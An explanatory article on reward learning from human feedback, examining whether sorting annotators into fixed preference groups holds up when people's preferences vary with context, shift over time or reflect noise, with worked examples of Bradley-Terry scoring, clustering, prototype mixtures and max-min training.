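# Changing user preferences and the limits of fixed preference groups in reward learning

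## Preference groups and the claim that people do not stay in them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of the systems' outputs. Developers use it mainly for language models, and mainly for qualities that no program can easily check, such as whether a reply is clear or its tone suits the person who asked. It usually produces a single function that scores replies for everyone. Because people disagree about what makes a good reply, some researchers sort them into preference groups, which are sets of people whom the system treats as wanting the same things, and learn one scoring function per group. The sorting is useful only while people keep the preferences they had when they were sorted, and critics of the approach doubt that they do.

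### Learning from human feedback

Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) that the process starts with a language model that can already follow instructions and then takes three more steps.

First, the developers collect comparisons. An annotator, a person whose judgements serve as training data, reads a prompt and two responses to it and picks the better one. The responses often differ in manner. Lambert gives the example of a user who is panicking about a presentation the next day. One reply tells the user to practise the slides, get some sleep and stop overthinking. The other is warmer, calling the stress a normal reaction and suggesting a single run-through before bed, and neither reply is wrong. The annotator's pick is called a pairwise comparison, and it records which reply she preferred but not why.

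Second, the developers fit a reward model, usually a language model altered so that it puts out a single number, the score, for a prompt and a response. Annotators supply picks rather than scores, so something has to connect the two. The standard choice is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, the probability that a person prefers A is

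P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)]))

Suppose the warm reply scores 2 and the blunt one 1. The formula gives a 73% chance that an annotator picks the warm reply. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same probability, since only the gap matters. A gap of zero gives 50%, and a gap of three gives 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' actual picks as probable as possible. The penalty on each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual pick. In this example, the penalty is 0.31 if the annotator chose the warm reply and 1.31 if she chose the blunt one. Improbable picks therefore move the scores most. Lambert describes the formula as a useful approximation, not a law of nature.

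Third, the developers train the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly, usually with a constraint that keeps the language model from changing too much. They don't need to consult the annotators at this stage, because the scores stand in for the annotators' judgments for as long as the developers use the reward model.

RLHF is now one of several training stages. Developers also train models on example dialogues and on problems whose answers a program can check, such as those in mathematics. For matters of taste, they still rely largely on human comparisons and the reward models fitted to them.

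### One reward model for everyone, or one for each group

The Bradley-Terry formula gives each response a score but has no term for the person judging it. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) gives an example in which 60% of annotators like direct responses and 40% like nuanced caveats. Fitting one model to all their comparisons puts the direct response about 0.41 ahead, because that is the gap at which the formula returns 60%. The gap would be the same if every annotator slightly preferred directness and chose it six times in ten, so the pooled scores cannot be used to distinguish these two populations. Training the system to score well then pushes it towards direct responses for all users, including the 40% who wanted something else. A user with minority tastes in formality, detail and style gets a system that is wrong for them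 on all three.

Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, compared pooling all preferences with learning each kind separately. Learning them separately raised overall accuracy from 46.9% to 67.9% and narrowed the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points. The setting was controlled and noise-free, so these figures can't be used to estimate how badly a deployed assistant treats minorities. But the comparison shows that averaging alone can lower accuracy and widen the gap between groups, even without careless annotators.

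Preference groups address this directly. Developers divide annotators by demographic traits, or by clustering people whose past choices look alike, and fit a reward model to each group's comparisons. In the 60/40 case, one group's model would rank the direct response well ahead and the other's would rank it well behind. The system then records which group a new user belongs to, called a group assignment, and answers accordingly.

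### The claim and its source

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, object that methods of this kind assume each group has a "stable, coherent preference vector", or fixed set of tastes, that "carries over" when the situation changes. They argue that human preferences are "fluid and highly context-dependent", and warn in an appendix that stable groups may not reflect "real-world fluidity in user preferences". They also object that people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply, and that very small groups may leave too little data to learn from. They propose dropping groups and learning a small set of reward functions that together reproduce how annotators split on each comparison.

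That paper assumes that preferences are fluid rather than demonstrating it. Its experiments use the share of annotators who chose each response, which does not show whether any one of them would choose the same way again. Its mathematical model also allows less fluidity than its introduction describes. The model gives each annotator a preference relation that can vary with the prompt but not over time, so an annotator may want different things from a poem and a tax form but never changes her mind about either.

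In both places the only citation for the claim is *Aligning Language Models to User Opinions* (Hwang, Majumder and Tandon, 2023). It uses OpinionQA, a dataset built from American public opinion polls for *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023). The dataset covers 15 topics, with about 100 questions and 5,340 respondents on each. Hwang and colleagues took pairs of respondents who shared all their recorded demographics, such as age, sex, race, region, education and income, and measured how far their answers agreed using Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. The values clustered around 0.5 according to the text, or 0.4 according to a figure caption. In one example, two Asian women are both political independents, but one thinks violence in video games contributes a fair amount to gun violence and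 the other thinks it contributes not too much.

Political ideology did not determine people's opinions either. Around 80% of pairs with similar opinions had different ideologies, but this is weak evidence because some 84% of all pairs did, so the figure is close to what chance would give. The paper's other tables are more informative. On political questions, 16% of all pairs held similar opinions, compared with 38% of pairs with the same ideology. On guns, the rise was smaller, from 45% to 53%. Group labels evidently carry some information about what a person thinks but leave a good deal out.

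Hwang and colleagues also tested how well a GPT-3 model could predict individual respondents' answers. It was right 43% of the time with no information about the person, 47% with demographics and ideology, and 54% when they added the eight most relevant of that person's other answers. They call these "past opinions", but they split the answers by question, not by date. A fifth of a respondent's answers on a topic went into the prompt, and the rest served as the test. If anything, the result mildly supports coherence, since a person's answers to some questions helped to predict their answers to others.

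The study does not measure change over time or across contexts, because no participant answers the same question twice. Its only support for the claim that preferences change is a sentence in the introduction, with no citation of its own, which says users have "nuanced opinions that can change over time and vary depending on context". The study does support a related criticism, that people with similar profiles disagree. It also concerns survey opinions, which differ from judgements of an assistant's replies.

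The claim may still be true. Other writers on RLHF also take it for granted. Lambert, for example, says in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* that preferences drift during and after labelling and depend on context and framing, and he traces this to psychology and behavioural economics. Halpern and colleagues cite a weak source for a common view. Evidence for it has to come from studies that measure the same people's preferences more than once.

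### Three assumptions in one group

A preference group needs three different properties. It must be coherent, meaning that its members agree with one another. Each member's preferences must also carry over from one situation to another and be stable over time. Hwang and colleagues tested whether members agree by comparing different people. Testing whether preferences carry over requires observing one person in several situations. Testing whether they are stable requires asking the same person the same question again later, in the same situation.

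A preference group can accommodate preferences that vary by situation if they vary in the same way for every member. A reward model receives the prompt along with the response, so a single group's model can give bluntness a high score for computer code and a low one for a love letter. Problems arise when people who agree in one situation disagree in another. Two programmers may both want blunt comments on their code while only one of them wants blunt comments on his short stories. A developer who forms groups from comparisons about code will put them together, and the group's model will then serve at least one of them badly on fiction. Problems also arise when the prompt leaves out the information that determines the preference, as when a user wants short answers at work and long ones at home but types the same question in both places.

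Preferences can also change in more than one way. If everyone in a group changes in the same way, the group assignments remain correct but the reward model is out of date, which new comparisons from the group can fix. If only one member changes, the model is still right for the others but her assignment is now wrong, and more data from the rest of the group will not help her.

### Noise, context dependence and lasting change

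Suppose a user asks an assistant for feedback on her code and on a personal essay. For code, she wants to be told bluntly what is wrong and why. For the essay, she prefers a gentler reply that begins with what works. She makes the same choices whenever the assistant offers her both styles. This is context dependence. Her preferences differ between situations but stay the same within each one, so she isn't changing her mind when she switches from code to the essay.

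One evening, she is in a hurry and clicks on the gentle reply to a piece of code. The next morning, she sees the same two replies and picks the blunt one, as usual. The slip is noise, which means variation in her answers that doesn't reflect a difference in what she prefers.

A year later, she is tired of encouragement and wants blunt feedback on her essays too. She still wants it when asked about the same sort of essay the following month. This is a lasting change, a shift that persists when the same question is asked again in the same situation. It also removes her earlier context dependence, since she now wants the same manner of feedback for both kinds of work. The fluidity that matters for preference groups includes context dependence and lasting change, but not noise.

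Real answers are not always so easy to classify. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found an annotator who had scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. These scores are most naturally read as noise, since it is hard to believe that anyone holds three views of a greeting. Another annotator scored a neutral answer to whether Kanye is a good role model at 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that the answer can look balanced or evasive, depending on which consideration the reader is thinking about most. If some recurring feature of the situation makes one consideration more prominent, the difference is context dependence. Otherwise, a system cannot anticipate the difference and can do little better than treat it as noise, although the scores still give some indication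 of what the annotator cares about.

A single unexpected pick could be any of the three. Wu and Bodhwani (2026) note in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* that repeated observations can help separate lasting preferences from shifts with context or time. The Bradley-Terry model does not separate them on its own. When one person picks A on some days and B on others for the same prompt, the fitted gap between their scores shrinks, whatever the cause.

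The cause matters for the user with the code and the essays. A system that mistakes her hurried click for a change of mind will move her to the wrong group. But if it treats her year-old preference for gentleness as permanent and her new picks as slips, it will keep praising essays that she wants criticized.

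## How reward-learning methods form and use groups

Developers can group people by demographics, group them by past choices, or describe each person as a blend of a few typical people. The choice of method affects how easily a system mistakes a hurried click for a change in preferences. With all three methods, each person's description stays fixed until someone refits the system.

### Groups from demographic labels

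The simplest way to form groups is to ask annotators about themselves and divide them by combinations of traits such as age, sex, education and region. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) list race, ethnicity, age and gender among the reasons that populations contain subgroups with different preferences, but their method infers the groups from people's choices.

Labels let the system place a new user in a group before she has compared anything. But people with the same labels often disagree, as Hwang and colleagues found in opinion polls. Combining labels also creates many small groups. Two sexes, five age bands, four levels of education and six regions make 240 groups, so 1,000 annotators would average about four per group.

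A person's preferences can also change while her group label stays the same. Her year of birth never changes and her education seldom does after thirty, so the label can remain accurate long after she has stopped wanting what the group wants. Conversely, someone who turns 45 or moves to another region may change groups without any change in preferences.

### Groups from recorded choices

Clustering groups people by their choices rather than their traits, so developers have to record who made each comparison. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) gives a mathematical reason to keep this information. When people's preferences differ, anonymous comparisons are not enough to recover the population's average reward.

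Chakraborty and colleagues cluster annotators with expectation-maximization, a standard statistical procedure for problems with two unknowns that depend on each other. If the developers knew the groups, they could fit the reward models, and if they had the reward models, they could sort people into groups. Since they have neither, they guess and then improve the guess in a loop:

1. Start with one rough reward model for each group.
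2. Take all of an annotator's comparisons and work out how probable her picks are under each reward model, by multiplying together the Bradley-Terry probabilities of the individual picks. Assign her to the group whose model gives the highest result, and do the same for everyone else.
3. Refit each reward model to the comparisons of the people now in its group.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results settle.

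Suppose six annotators each judge ten pairs of replies, with one blunt and one gentle reply in every pair. For simplicity, each reward model is a single number, the blunt reply's reward minus the gentle reply's. Group 1's model starts at 1.39, which gives an 80% chance of choosing the blunt reply, and Group 2's starts at zero, which gives a 50% chance.

Ana picks the blunt reply in nine of her ten choices. The probability of her picks is 2.7% (0.8⁹ × 0.2) under Group 1's model and 0.1% (0.5¹⁰) under Group 2's, so she goes into Group 1. The table shows the same calculation for everyone.

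| Annotator | Blunt picks out of 10 | Probability under Group 1's starting model | Probability under Group 2's starting model | Group on first pass | Group on second pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 9 | 2.7% | 0.1% | 1 | 1 |
| Ben | 8 | 0.67% | 0.1% | 1 | 1 |
| Carla | 8 | 0.67% | 0.1% | 1 | 1 |
| Dana | 6 | 0.04% | 0.1% | 2 | 1 |
| Eli | 2 | 0.0002% | 0.1% | 2 | 2 |
| Farah | 1 | 0.00004% | 0.1% | 2 | 2 |

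The method then completes the pass by refitting each group's model to its members' picks. Ana, Ben and Carla made 25 blunt picks out of 30, so the lead in Group 1's model rises to 1.61, which gives an 83% chance of a blunt pick. Dana, Eli and Farah made nine out of 30, so the lead in Group 2's model falls to −0.85, which gives a 30% chance.

On the second pass, Dana moves from Group 2 to Group 1. Group 2's model now favours gentle replies more strongly than she does, and her picks are about 1.5 times as probable under Group 1's model. After another refit, nobody else changes groups and the loop stops.

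By then Dana's picks are 93 times as probable under Group 1's model as under Group 2's, so her assignment to Group 1 looks almost certain, even though she picked the blunt reply only six times out of ten. Most of the apparent certainty comes from her move out of Group 2, because it left that group with only Eli and Farah, who nearly always chose the gentle reply.

Now suppose five of Dana's comparisons were about code and five were about essays, and she picked the blunt reply every time for code but only once for essays. Step 2 multiplies all ten probabilities together and gives her one label, Group 1, so she will get blunt comments on her essays. Even a reward model that takes the prompt into account won't help her much if Ana, Ben and Carla like bluntness everywhere, because their comparisons outnumber hers.

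The outcome would be the same if she had made her gentle picks in January and her blunt ones in June. The order of the factors doesn't affect a product, so the algorithm can't distinguish a person who changed her mind from one who had mixed preferences all along. It assumes stable preferences both when it pools a person's choices across topics and dates and when it gives her a single label.

Chakraborty and colleagues tested the loop on 60 users simulated by GPT-4, drawn from two groups and instructed to judge replies according to set preferences. After the fourth pass, the algorithm had placed every user in the correct group. The loop can therefore recover stable groups when they exist, but the test doesn't show how it handles people who change, because the simulated users followed the same instructions throughout.

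Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, also assign each person to one cluster based on all of that person's comparisons. They sorted the five most prolific annotators in a dataset of Reddit post summaries into two clusters. With an eight-billion-parameter language model, the clustered reward models predicted the annotators' choices significantly better than a single pooled model did. But five people is a very small sample for testing clustering, and each of them supplied 5,373 training comparisons, far more than an ordinary user would make.

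### Blends of prototypes

Sorting everyone into exactly one group cannot represent people whose preferences fall between groups. *PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) describes each person as a mixture of prototypes, which are typical sets of preferences that the method learns from everyone's comparisons together. It builds on the ideal point model from psychology, in which each person has a favourite point in a space of options and prefers whichever option is closer to it.

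In a simplified example, the space has one dimension, the length of a reply. The concise prototype's ideal is 100 words and the thorough prototype's is 300. A user, Iris, has a weight of 0.75 on the concise prototype and 0.25 on the thorough one. (Weights can't be negative and must add up to one.) Her ideal is therefore 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 300 = 150 words. She prefers a 120-word reply to a 250-word one because it is 30 words from her ideal rather than 100. The real method learns a space with many dimensions from the data, and these dimensions may not correspond to anything as easy to name as length.

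One version of PAL uses the same ideal point for every prompt, while the other makes each prototype a rule that produces an ideal for each prompt. In the second version, the concise prototype's ideal might be 50 words for a question about code and 200 for feedback on an essay, and the thorough prototype's might be 150 and 600. Iris's ideal would then be 75 words for code and 300 for essays. This lets the ideal vary somewhat with context, but the model still treats Iris as three-quarters concise on every subject and at all times.

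That restriction matters for someone whose preferences fully match the concise prototype on code and the thorough one on essays. She would need weights of 1 and 0 for code and 0 and 1 for essays, but PAL gives her only one set. An additional prototype could capture her pattern if enough other people shared it for PAL to learn it.

Partial membership is easy to confuse with membership that changes. Iris is a stable mixture, with the same intermediate taste all year. Suppose another user, Omar, wants 100-word replies in January and 300-word replies by July. If he makes the same number of comparisons in each month, PAL will tend to give him weights near 0.5 and 0.5, which put his ideal at about 200 words, a length he never wanted. Equal weights can therefore describe a stable intermediate preference or the average of two different preferences, and we can't tell which from the weights alone.

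Giving each person a probability of belonging to each group, as some clustering methods do, doesn't capture changing preferences either. A probability of 0.5 means that it is uncertain which group someone belongs to, not that the person is moving between groups. To follow Omar, a system has to let his weights or his group assignment change over time. Some clustering methods do this by allowing people to switch groups.

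To add a new user to PAL, the developers keep the existing prototypes and estimate only her weights, which takes a small number of comparisons. Each additional prototype adds a weight, though, so they need more comparisons from her. In Chen and colleagues' simulations, learning several prototypes from too few comparisons per person gave worse predictions than assuming that everyone was alike.

### How distinct the groups are

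A clustering algorithm will divide people into three groups if a developer asks for three, even if they don't naturally fall into three groups. Developers therefore need a measure of how real the divisions are. Gopinadh and colleagues report two such measures.

They simulated 60 raters in three built-in groups of 20, which favoured concise, detailed or technical answers. They converted each response a rater preferred into a list of numbers representing its content, then averaged the lists for each rater. They added a number for response length and clustered the raters by how close their averages were. They tried two to six clusters and settled on three, with a silhouette score of 0.199 and an adjusted Rand index of 0.443.

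The silhouette score measures how well separated the clusters are. For each person, let a be the average distance to the other members of her own cluster and b the average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. Her score is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

and the silhouette score for the whole clustering is the average over everyone. A value near 1 means tight clusters that lie far apart. A value near 0 means that people sit about as close to the next cluster as to their own, and a negative value means that they sit closer to the next one. A rater who scores exactly 0.199 is 80% as far from its own cluster's members as from the nearest other cluster's. That is a weak separation, with many raters near a border.

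The adjusted Rand index compares two groupings of the same people by counting the pairs of people that both groupings put together or both keep apart. It then corrects for agreement expected by chance, so that 0 means no better than chance and 1 means identical groupings. Gopinadh and colleagues compared the clusters they found with the groups they had built in. With three clusters of 20, random sorting would get about 56% of pairs right. An index of 0.443 would correspond to about 76%, so the clustering recovered a good part of the true structure but got roughly one pair in four wrong.

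Gopinadh and colleagues attribute the low silhouette score to soft boundaries between their groups, which differ in style rather than meaning. They take the Rand index as support for using three clusters. Both readings are reasonable, but the result suggests that groups among real people may be hard to find. These raters were constructed as three distinct groups, with 80 to 85% consistency within each, and the algorithm still misplaced many of them. Weak separation also makes assignments unstable, because a few different picks can move a person near a border into another group even when her preferences haven't changed.

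With real people, there are no known groups to check against, so developers can't calculate how many people they have placed correctly. They could, however, cluster the same annotators once on January's comparisons and again on June's, then use the adjusted Rand index to measure how far the two sets of assignments agree. None of the experiments described here does this. The silhouette score can't replace this test, because people can form tight, well-separated clusters in both months even if the members of each cluster have changed a lot.

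Grouping has so far helped only slightly on real data. In *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026) sorted 21 annotators of Reddit summaries into two clusters. A pooled reward model identified the preferred summary 52.1% of the time, compared with 53.2% and 52.7% for the two clusters' own models and 50% for guessing. They call the work preliminary and do not report the pooled model's accuracy on each cluster, so the clusters' models may have been tested on people who were slightly easier to predict.

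The choice of method may affect which annotators look alike. In the same study, Shashidhar and colleagues described each annotator with eight learned numbers, then with sixteen, and listed the most similar pairs each time. No pair appears in both lists, and the highest listed similarity fell from 0.80 to 0.45, on a scale where 1 means identical direction. If a technical setting can change people's nearest neighbours this much, a developer who later finds someone in a new group shouldn't conclude that the person has changed.

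PAL also gained much more from modelling groups in artificial data than in real data. When Chen and colleagues added colour filters to images to create two groups with opposing tastes, PAL predicted choices with 95.2% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for a single reward model. On real comparisons of Reddit summaries, increasing the number of prototypes from one to five raised accuracy only from 59.28% to 59.66%.

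This could mean that real people differ less than proponents of grouping think. Chen and colleagues blame the data instead. The organisers of these datasets gave annotators strict rules, monitored their performance and, for the summaries, kept only annotators who agreed well enough with the researchers. In one large image dataset, people who judged the same pair in the training data agreed 94% of the time. Annotators who apply someone else's rules reveal little about their own preferences, so such data can't show whether ordinary users form distinct groups.

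### Training for the worst-served group

Once developers have a reward model for each group, they can train a separate language model for each or one that serves everybody. A single language model needs some way of settling conflicts between the groups. Chakraborty and colleagues borrow a principle from social choice theory, the study of collective decisions, under which a society should make its worst-off members as well off as possible. Their max-min objective is

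max over π of { min over u of E[r_u(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) }

Here π is the language model in training, u is a group, and E[r_u(x, y)] is the average score that the group's reward model gives to the language model's responses y to prompts x. The last term is the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model π_ref, and β sets its strength. In each round of training, the developers calculate every group's average score, find the group with the lowest score and adjust the language model to raise that score. A different group may have the lowest score in the next round.

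Suppose 80% of users belong to a group that scores blunt replies at 8, gentle ones at 3 and frank but kind ones at 6. The other 20% score them at 2, 7 and 6. A system that maximizes the average over all users chooses blunt replies, which average 6.8, compared with 6 for frank but kind ones. Max-min training chooses the frank but kind replies because their lowest score from either group is 6, compared with 2 for blunt replies and 3 for gentle ones. *MPO* (2025) relates this to the common practice of maximizing a weighted sum of rewards, with max-min training using the least favourable weights.

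The example works only if a score of 6 means the same thing in both groups. The Bradley-Terry model depends only on the differences between scores, so adding five points to all of one group's scores would not change any prediction about that group, but it could make that group look like the best served. Developers therefore have to put the groups' scores on a common scale before they can tell which group is worst off.

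In Chakraborty and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 compared the trained models' answers with those of the starting model, using each simulated group's preferences. For one pair of groups, the max-min model won 57.5% of the comparisons for one group and 60% for the other. A model trained on a single reward, with ten majority users for every minority user, won 55.1% for the majority and 45.1% for the minority.

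Max-min training has trouble when the worst-served group is also very small, because that group's reward model is trained on little data. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) repeated one of the earlier experiments with minorities of different sizes and found that the minority had to make up about 20% of the population before max-min training gave it roughly equal treatment. To address this, they learn a set of shared features from everyone's comparisons and give each group its own weights on those features. If all groups value correct answers, for example, the majority's data can help the system learn what a correct answer looks like.

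One test of feature sharing used film reviews, with a majority that preferred short reviews and a minority that wanted them both short and positive. When the minority supplied 1% of the data, sharing features raised its average score from 0.590 to 0.687, compared with 0.808 for training with the true preferences. On mathematics problems, sharing raised the score from 0.137 to 0.288 at a minority share of 5%, but lowered it from 0.317 to 0.277 at 15% and also lowered it at 20%. Sharing features with the majority seems to help most when a group has too little data of its own.

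SharedRep-RLHF assumes that preferences are as stable as they are in the method it improves on. Mukherjee and colleagues take the groups as known, assign each person to exactly one group, and keep each group's weights constant. They used formulas to generate the preferences in their experiments, so no one's preferences could change.

Outdated groups could do more harm under max-min training than under separate models. If a minority's reward model reflects what its members wanted two years ago, a separate language model trained on it will disappoint those members, but a max-min system may treat them as the worst-served group and adjust everyone's responses to suit preferences the group no longer holds.

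### The case for groups

Groups still solve a problem that purely individual models do not: most people supply very little data. Suppose a user has picked the blunt reply in seven comparisons out of ten. Her true rate could plausibly be from about 40% to nearly 100%. If 50 people grouped with her have made ten comparisons each, and 70% of those picks are blunt, the plausible range narrows to between 66% and 74%, provided they really share her taste.

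Park and colleagues express this trade-off in a theorem that bounds how far the clustered models fall short of the best model for each person. As the number of clusters grows, one part of the bound grows because each cluster has less data to learn from, while another part shrinks because people within a smaller cluster resemble each other more. The best number of clusters therefore depends on both the amount of data and how much people differ. Park and colleagues also argue for grouping on practical grounds, since training a separate language model for every user may be infeasible.

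Methods can also pool data through shared features, which can support an individual model for each person. But Park and colleagues' bound for that approach contains a term that only a person's own comparisons can reduce. Other people's data can reveal which features of a response people may like, but not how much weight this person gives each one. For a user with few comparisons, the group's average may be the best available guess.

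Groups can also protect minorities, because separate reward models prevent the majority from outvoting the minority. Chakraborty and colleagues trained a single reward model on equal numbers of users from two simulated groups, and it predicted one group's choices with 70.4% accuracy. When the other group outnumbered that group ten to one, accuracy for the smaller group fell to 42%, which is worse than chance, while accuracy for the larger group was 71.6%. They also proved that, under their assumptions, a single reward must leave a group with a shortfall that grows as its preferences become more distinctive and its share of the data shrinks.

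The protection covers only groups that the developers have identified. If they ask for two groups in a population with three kinds of people, the smallest kind will probably be placed in another group, where averaging can again hide its preferences. A fair result for a group also doesn't guarantee a fair result for each member. Dana's group may be served very well as a whole even if she gets the wrong kind of comments on every essay.

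Finally, groups make a system easier to inspect. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, point out that training on pooled comparisons already works like a voting rule, often without its designers noticing. Groups make some of that rule visible, because an outside auditor can ask how many groups there are, how many people belong to each, how accurately the system predicts each group's choices, and which group does worst. Gopinadh and colleagues call for audits of this kind before deployment. A single reward model has no groups to compare, and individual models for millions of users would be hard to review.

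An audit that tests each group's reward model on comparisons from the same period as the training data can pass a system even though many people's preferences have since changed. To detect the change, the auditor would have to ask the same people again.

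## What a single round of comparisons can miss

Preference datasets rarely contain two judgements of the same response by the same person. Ghafouri and colleagues give this as a reason for not using the most popular datasets in their study of consistency. One round of comparisons shows how a population splits on a question, but not whether each person would choose the same side again. Preference groups depend on people staying on the same side.

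### Two populations with the same split

As in the earlier example of direct and nuanced replies, a 60/40 split between responses A and B could come from two camps with fixed preferences or from people who each pick A at random 60% of the time. Preference groups make sense for the two camps, but in the second population they would only group people by which response they happened to pick.

Asking the same people the same question twice can distinguish the two populations. In the two-camp population, everyone repeats their answer. In the coin-toss population, a person picks A both times with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and B both times with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so the chance of repeating an answer is only 52%. If even ten people all repeat their answers, the coin-toss explanation looks poor, because a coin-toss population would produce that result in only about one of every 700 such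 tests.

In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) turn this into a general result. They count a pick of A as +1 and a pick of B as −1, and consider the average each person would reach over many repeats. Persistent disagreement, τ, is the variance of those averages across people. In the two-camp population, the averages are +1 and −1, and τ is 0.96. In the coin-toss population, everyone's average is 0.2, and τ is zero. Anonymous picks that split 60/40 are compatible with both values of τ and every value in between. Halpern and colleagues accept a similar limit on their own method, since many different mixtures of individual preferences fit the same anonymous data.

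Repeats measure τ through a simple relation:

(chance that two different people disagree) − (chance that one person disagrees with herself) = τ / 2

Two different people disagree 48% of the time in both populations. When the same person answers the same comparison twice, the two answers never differ in the two-camp population and differ 48% of the time in the coin-toss population. Calculating from these rates again gives 0.96 for the two-camp population and 0 for the coin-toss population.

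Real populations probably fall somewhere in the middle. Suppose people repeat their answers 76% of the time, so that τ is 0.48. Half of them could have firm views while the other half toss the weighted coin. It could also be that nobody is entirely firm and there are two loose camps, one picking A about 88% of the time and the other about 18%. Asking everyone the same question again measures how much persistent disagreement there is, but not how it is distributed. Learning the types takes richer data, and *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a result that learning them requires rankings of three or more responses.

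Forced choices can also hide indifference. Suppose 20% of people always prefer A, and the other 80% see no difference and pick at random. Half of the indifferent people pick A, which again makes 60% in total. An "about the same" button would immediately reveal the indifference. Saravanan and colleagues simulated questions that each called for a developer to average out noise, personalize, or ask for more information. A rule based on anonymous picks did little better than chance at choosing the right response. Adding either repeats or an abstention option resolved part of the confusion, but only the two together reliably resolved all of it. The simulated annotators followed the same model as the proofs, so the test supports the mathematics but doesn't show how real annotators behave.

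The relation also holds only if each person's leanings stay the same between the two answers and, given those leanings, the second answer is independent of the first. An annotator who remembers her first pick and repeats it to seem consistent makes disagreement look more persistent than it is.

Recording who made each comparison helps, but it doesn't replace repeating the comparisons later. A person who picks the shorter reply in nineteen pairs out of twenty is probably not choosing at random. If she judged all twenty pairs on one afternoon, though, she may just have been in a hurry. Her answers show only that she differed from other annotators at the time.

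### Hidden context

The person, her hurry and the date all affect the pick, but none of them appears in the prompt or the responses. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such influences hidden context, meaning any information that affects people's feedback but that the reward model does not receive. Let z stand for the hidden context and u(A, z) for how much a person values response A in it. The choice probabilities in the data are then

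P(A over B) = average over z of { 1 if u(A, z) > u(B, z); 0 if u(A, z) < u(B, z); ½ if they are equal }

The variable z can be the annotator's identity, the day of the week, the criterion she was applying or a momentary error of judgement. Averaging over z therefore mixes differences between people, context dependence and noise, along with lasting change if z includes the date. No one can tell from the average alone which of these produced it.

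Hidden context can produce a bad result even for a single user. Suppose someone sends 60% of her requests from work and 40% from home, and the system can't tell where each request comes from. The table gives hypothetical values for three lengths of reply.

| Reply | Value at work | Value at home | Average value | Average share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 10 | 0 | 6 | 60% |
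| Medium | 8 | 8 | 8 | 50% |
| Long | 5 | 10 | 7 | 40% |

The medium reply has the highest average value because it is nearly ideal both at work and at home. But the short reply beats both others whenever she is at work, so it wins the most comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a Bradley-Terry reward model, given unlimited comparisons of every pair, ranks responses by the last column, which voting theorists call the Borda count. The system will therefore give her short replies at home, where they are worth nothing. More comparisons would not fix this. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone, because a pick doesn't show how much the person cared.

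One proposed method learns a range of possible scores for each response rather than a single score. A wide range is a sign to developers that something outside the text is affecting people's judgements. The method was tested on a dataset in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without telling the model which was which. In one version of the method, the visible text accounted for 89% of the variation in scores when the model was trained on only the helpfulness data and 77% when it was trained on only the harmlessness data. On the combined data the figure fell to 53%, so the method had detected the effect of the missing variable, the criterion each annotator had used.

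Comparisons alone do not determine the width of such ranges, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*. If two responses' scores average one point apart and each has a standard deviation of 1, the response with the higher average wins 76% of the time. It wins just as often if the averages are two points apart and the standard deviations are 2. To determine the width, Fang and colleagues add rough labels for whether each response clears a low and a high bar for quality. Even then, the width alone doesn't show whether two groups of people have different preferences or one group's preferences change with mood.

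### Answers with no settled opinion behind them

Survey researchers have met the same problem. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that when people were asked the same political questions after a long interval, their new answers were often only weakly related to their old ones. He concluded that many respondents had no real opinion on these issues but answered anyway. Ghafouri and colleagues apply his idea to RLHF, where annotators must also answer whether or not they have a preference. Their clearest example is the annotator who gave the same friendly greeting three very different scores.

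Converse's "black-and-white" model divided respondents into people with firm opinions and people whose answers changed at random. Hill and Kriesi (2001), in *An Extension and Test of Converse's "Black-and-White" Model of Response Stability*, add people who change their opinions for a reason. A clustering algorithm will assign all three kinds of people to preference groups, even though someone who has changed her mind belongs in a different group from before and someone with no opinion doesn't belong in any.

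Critics of Converse blame the questions instead. In *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, Achen estimated that vague wording and vague answer categories accounted for nearly all of the inconsistency. More recently, *Is Survey Instability Due to Respondents Who Don't Understand Politics* concluded that people have stable preferences and change them only with reason, but make errors when they report them. In *Beyond Black and White*, Agerberg and Christensen take a position between Converse and his critics. They argue that people can be unsure what they think about an issue, and that changing answers are a natural result.

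Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that comparing AI responses may be easier than answering questions about foreign aid, especially when one response is plainly better. The reliability of a single round of comparisons is most in doubt for contested qualities such as political neutrality or emotional support, which are also the qualities for which developers are most likely to want separate preference groups.

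### Separating noise from change

Two rounds of comparisons can distinguish groups with different preferences from people answering at random only if preferences don't change between rounds. Otherwise, a different answer in the second round may be an error or a change of mind. Zaller and Feldman (1992) note that with only two points in time it is impossible to tell systematic change from random fluctuation. Shortening the gap between rounds gives preferences less time to change, but it also makes people more likely to remember their earlier answers.

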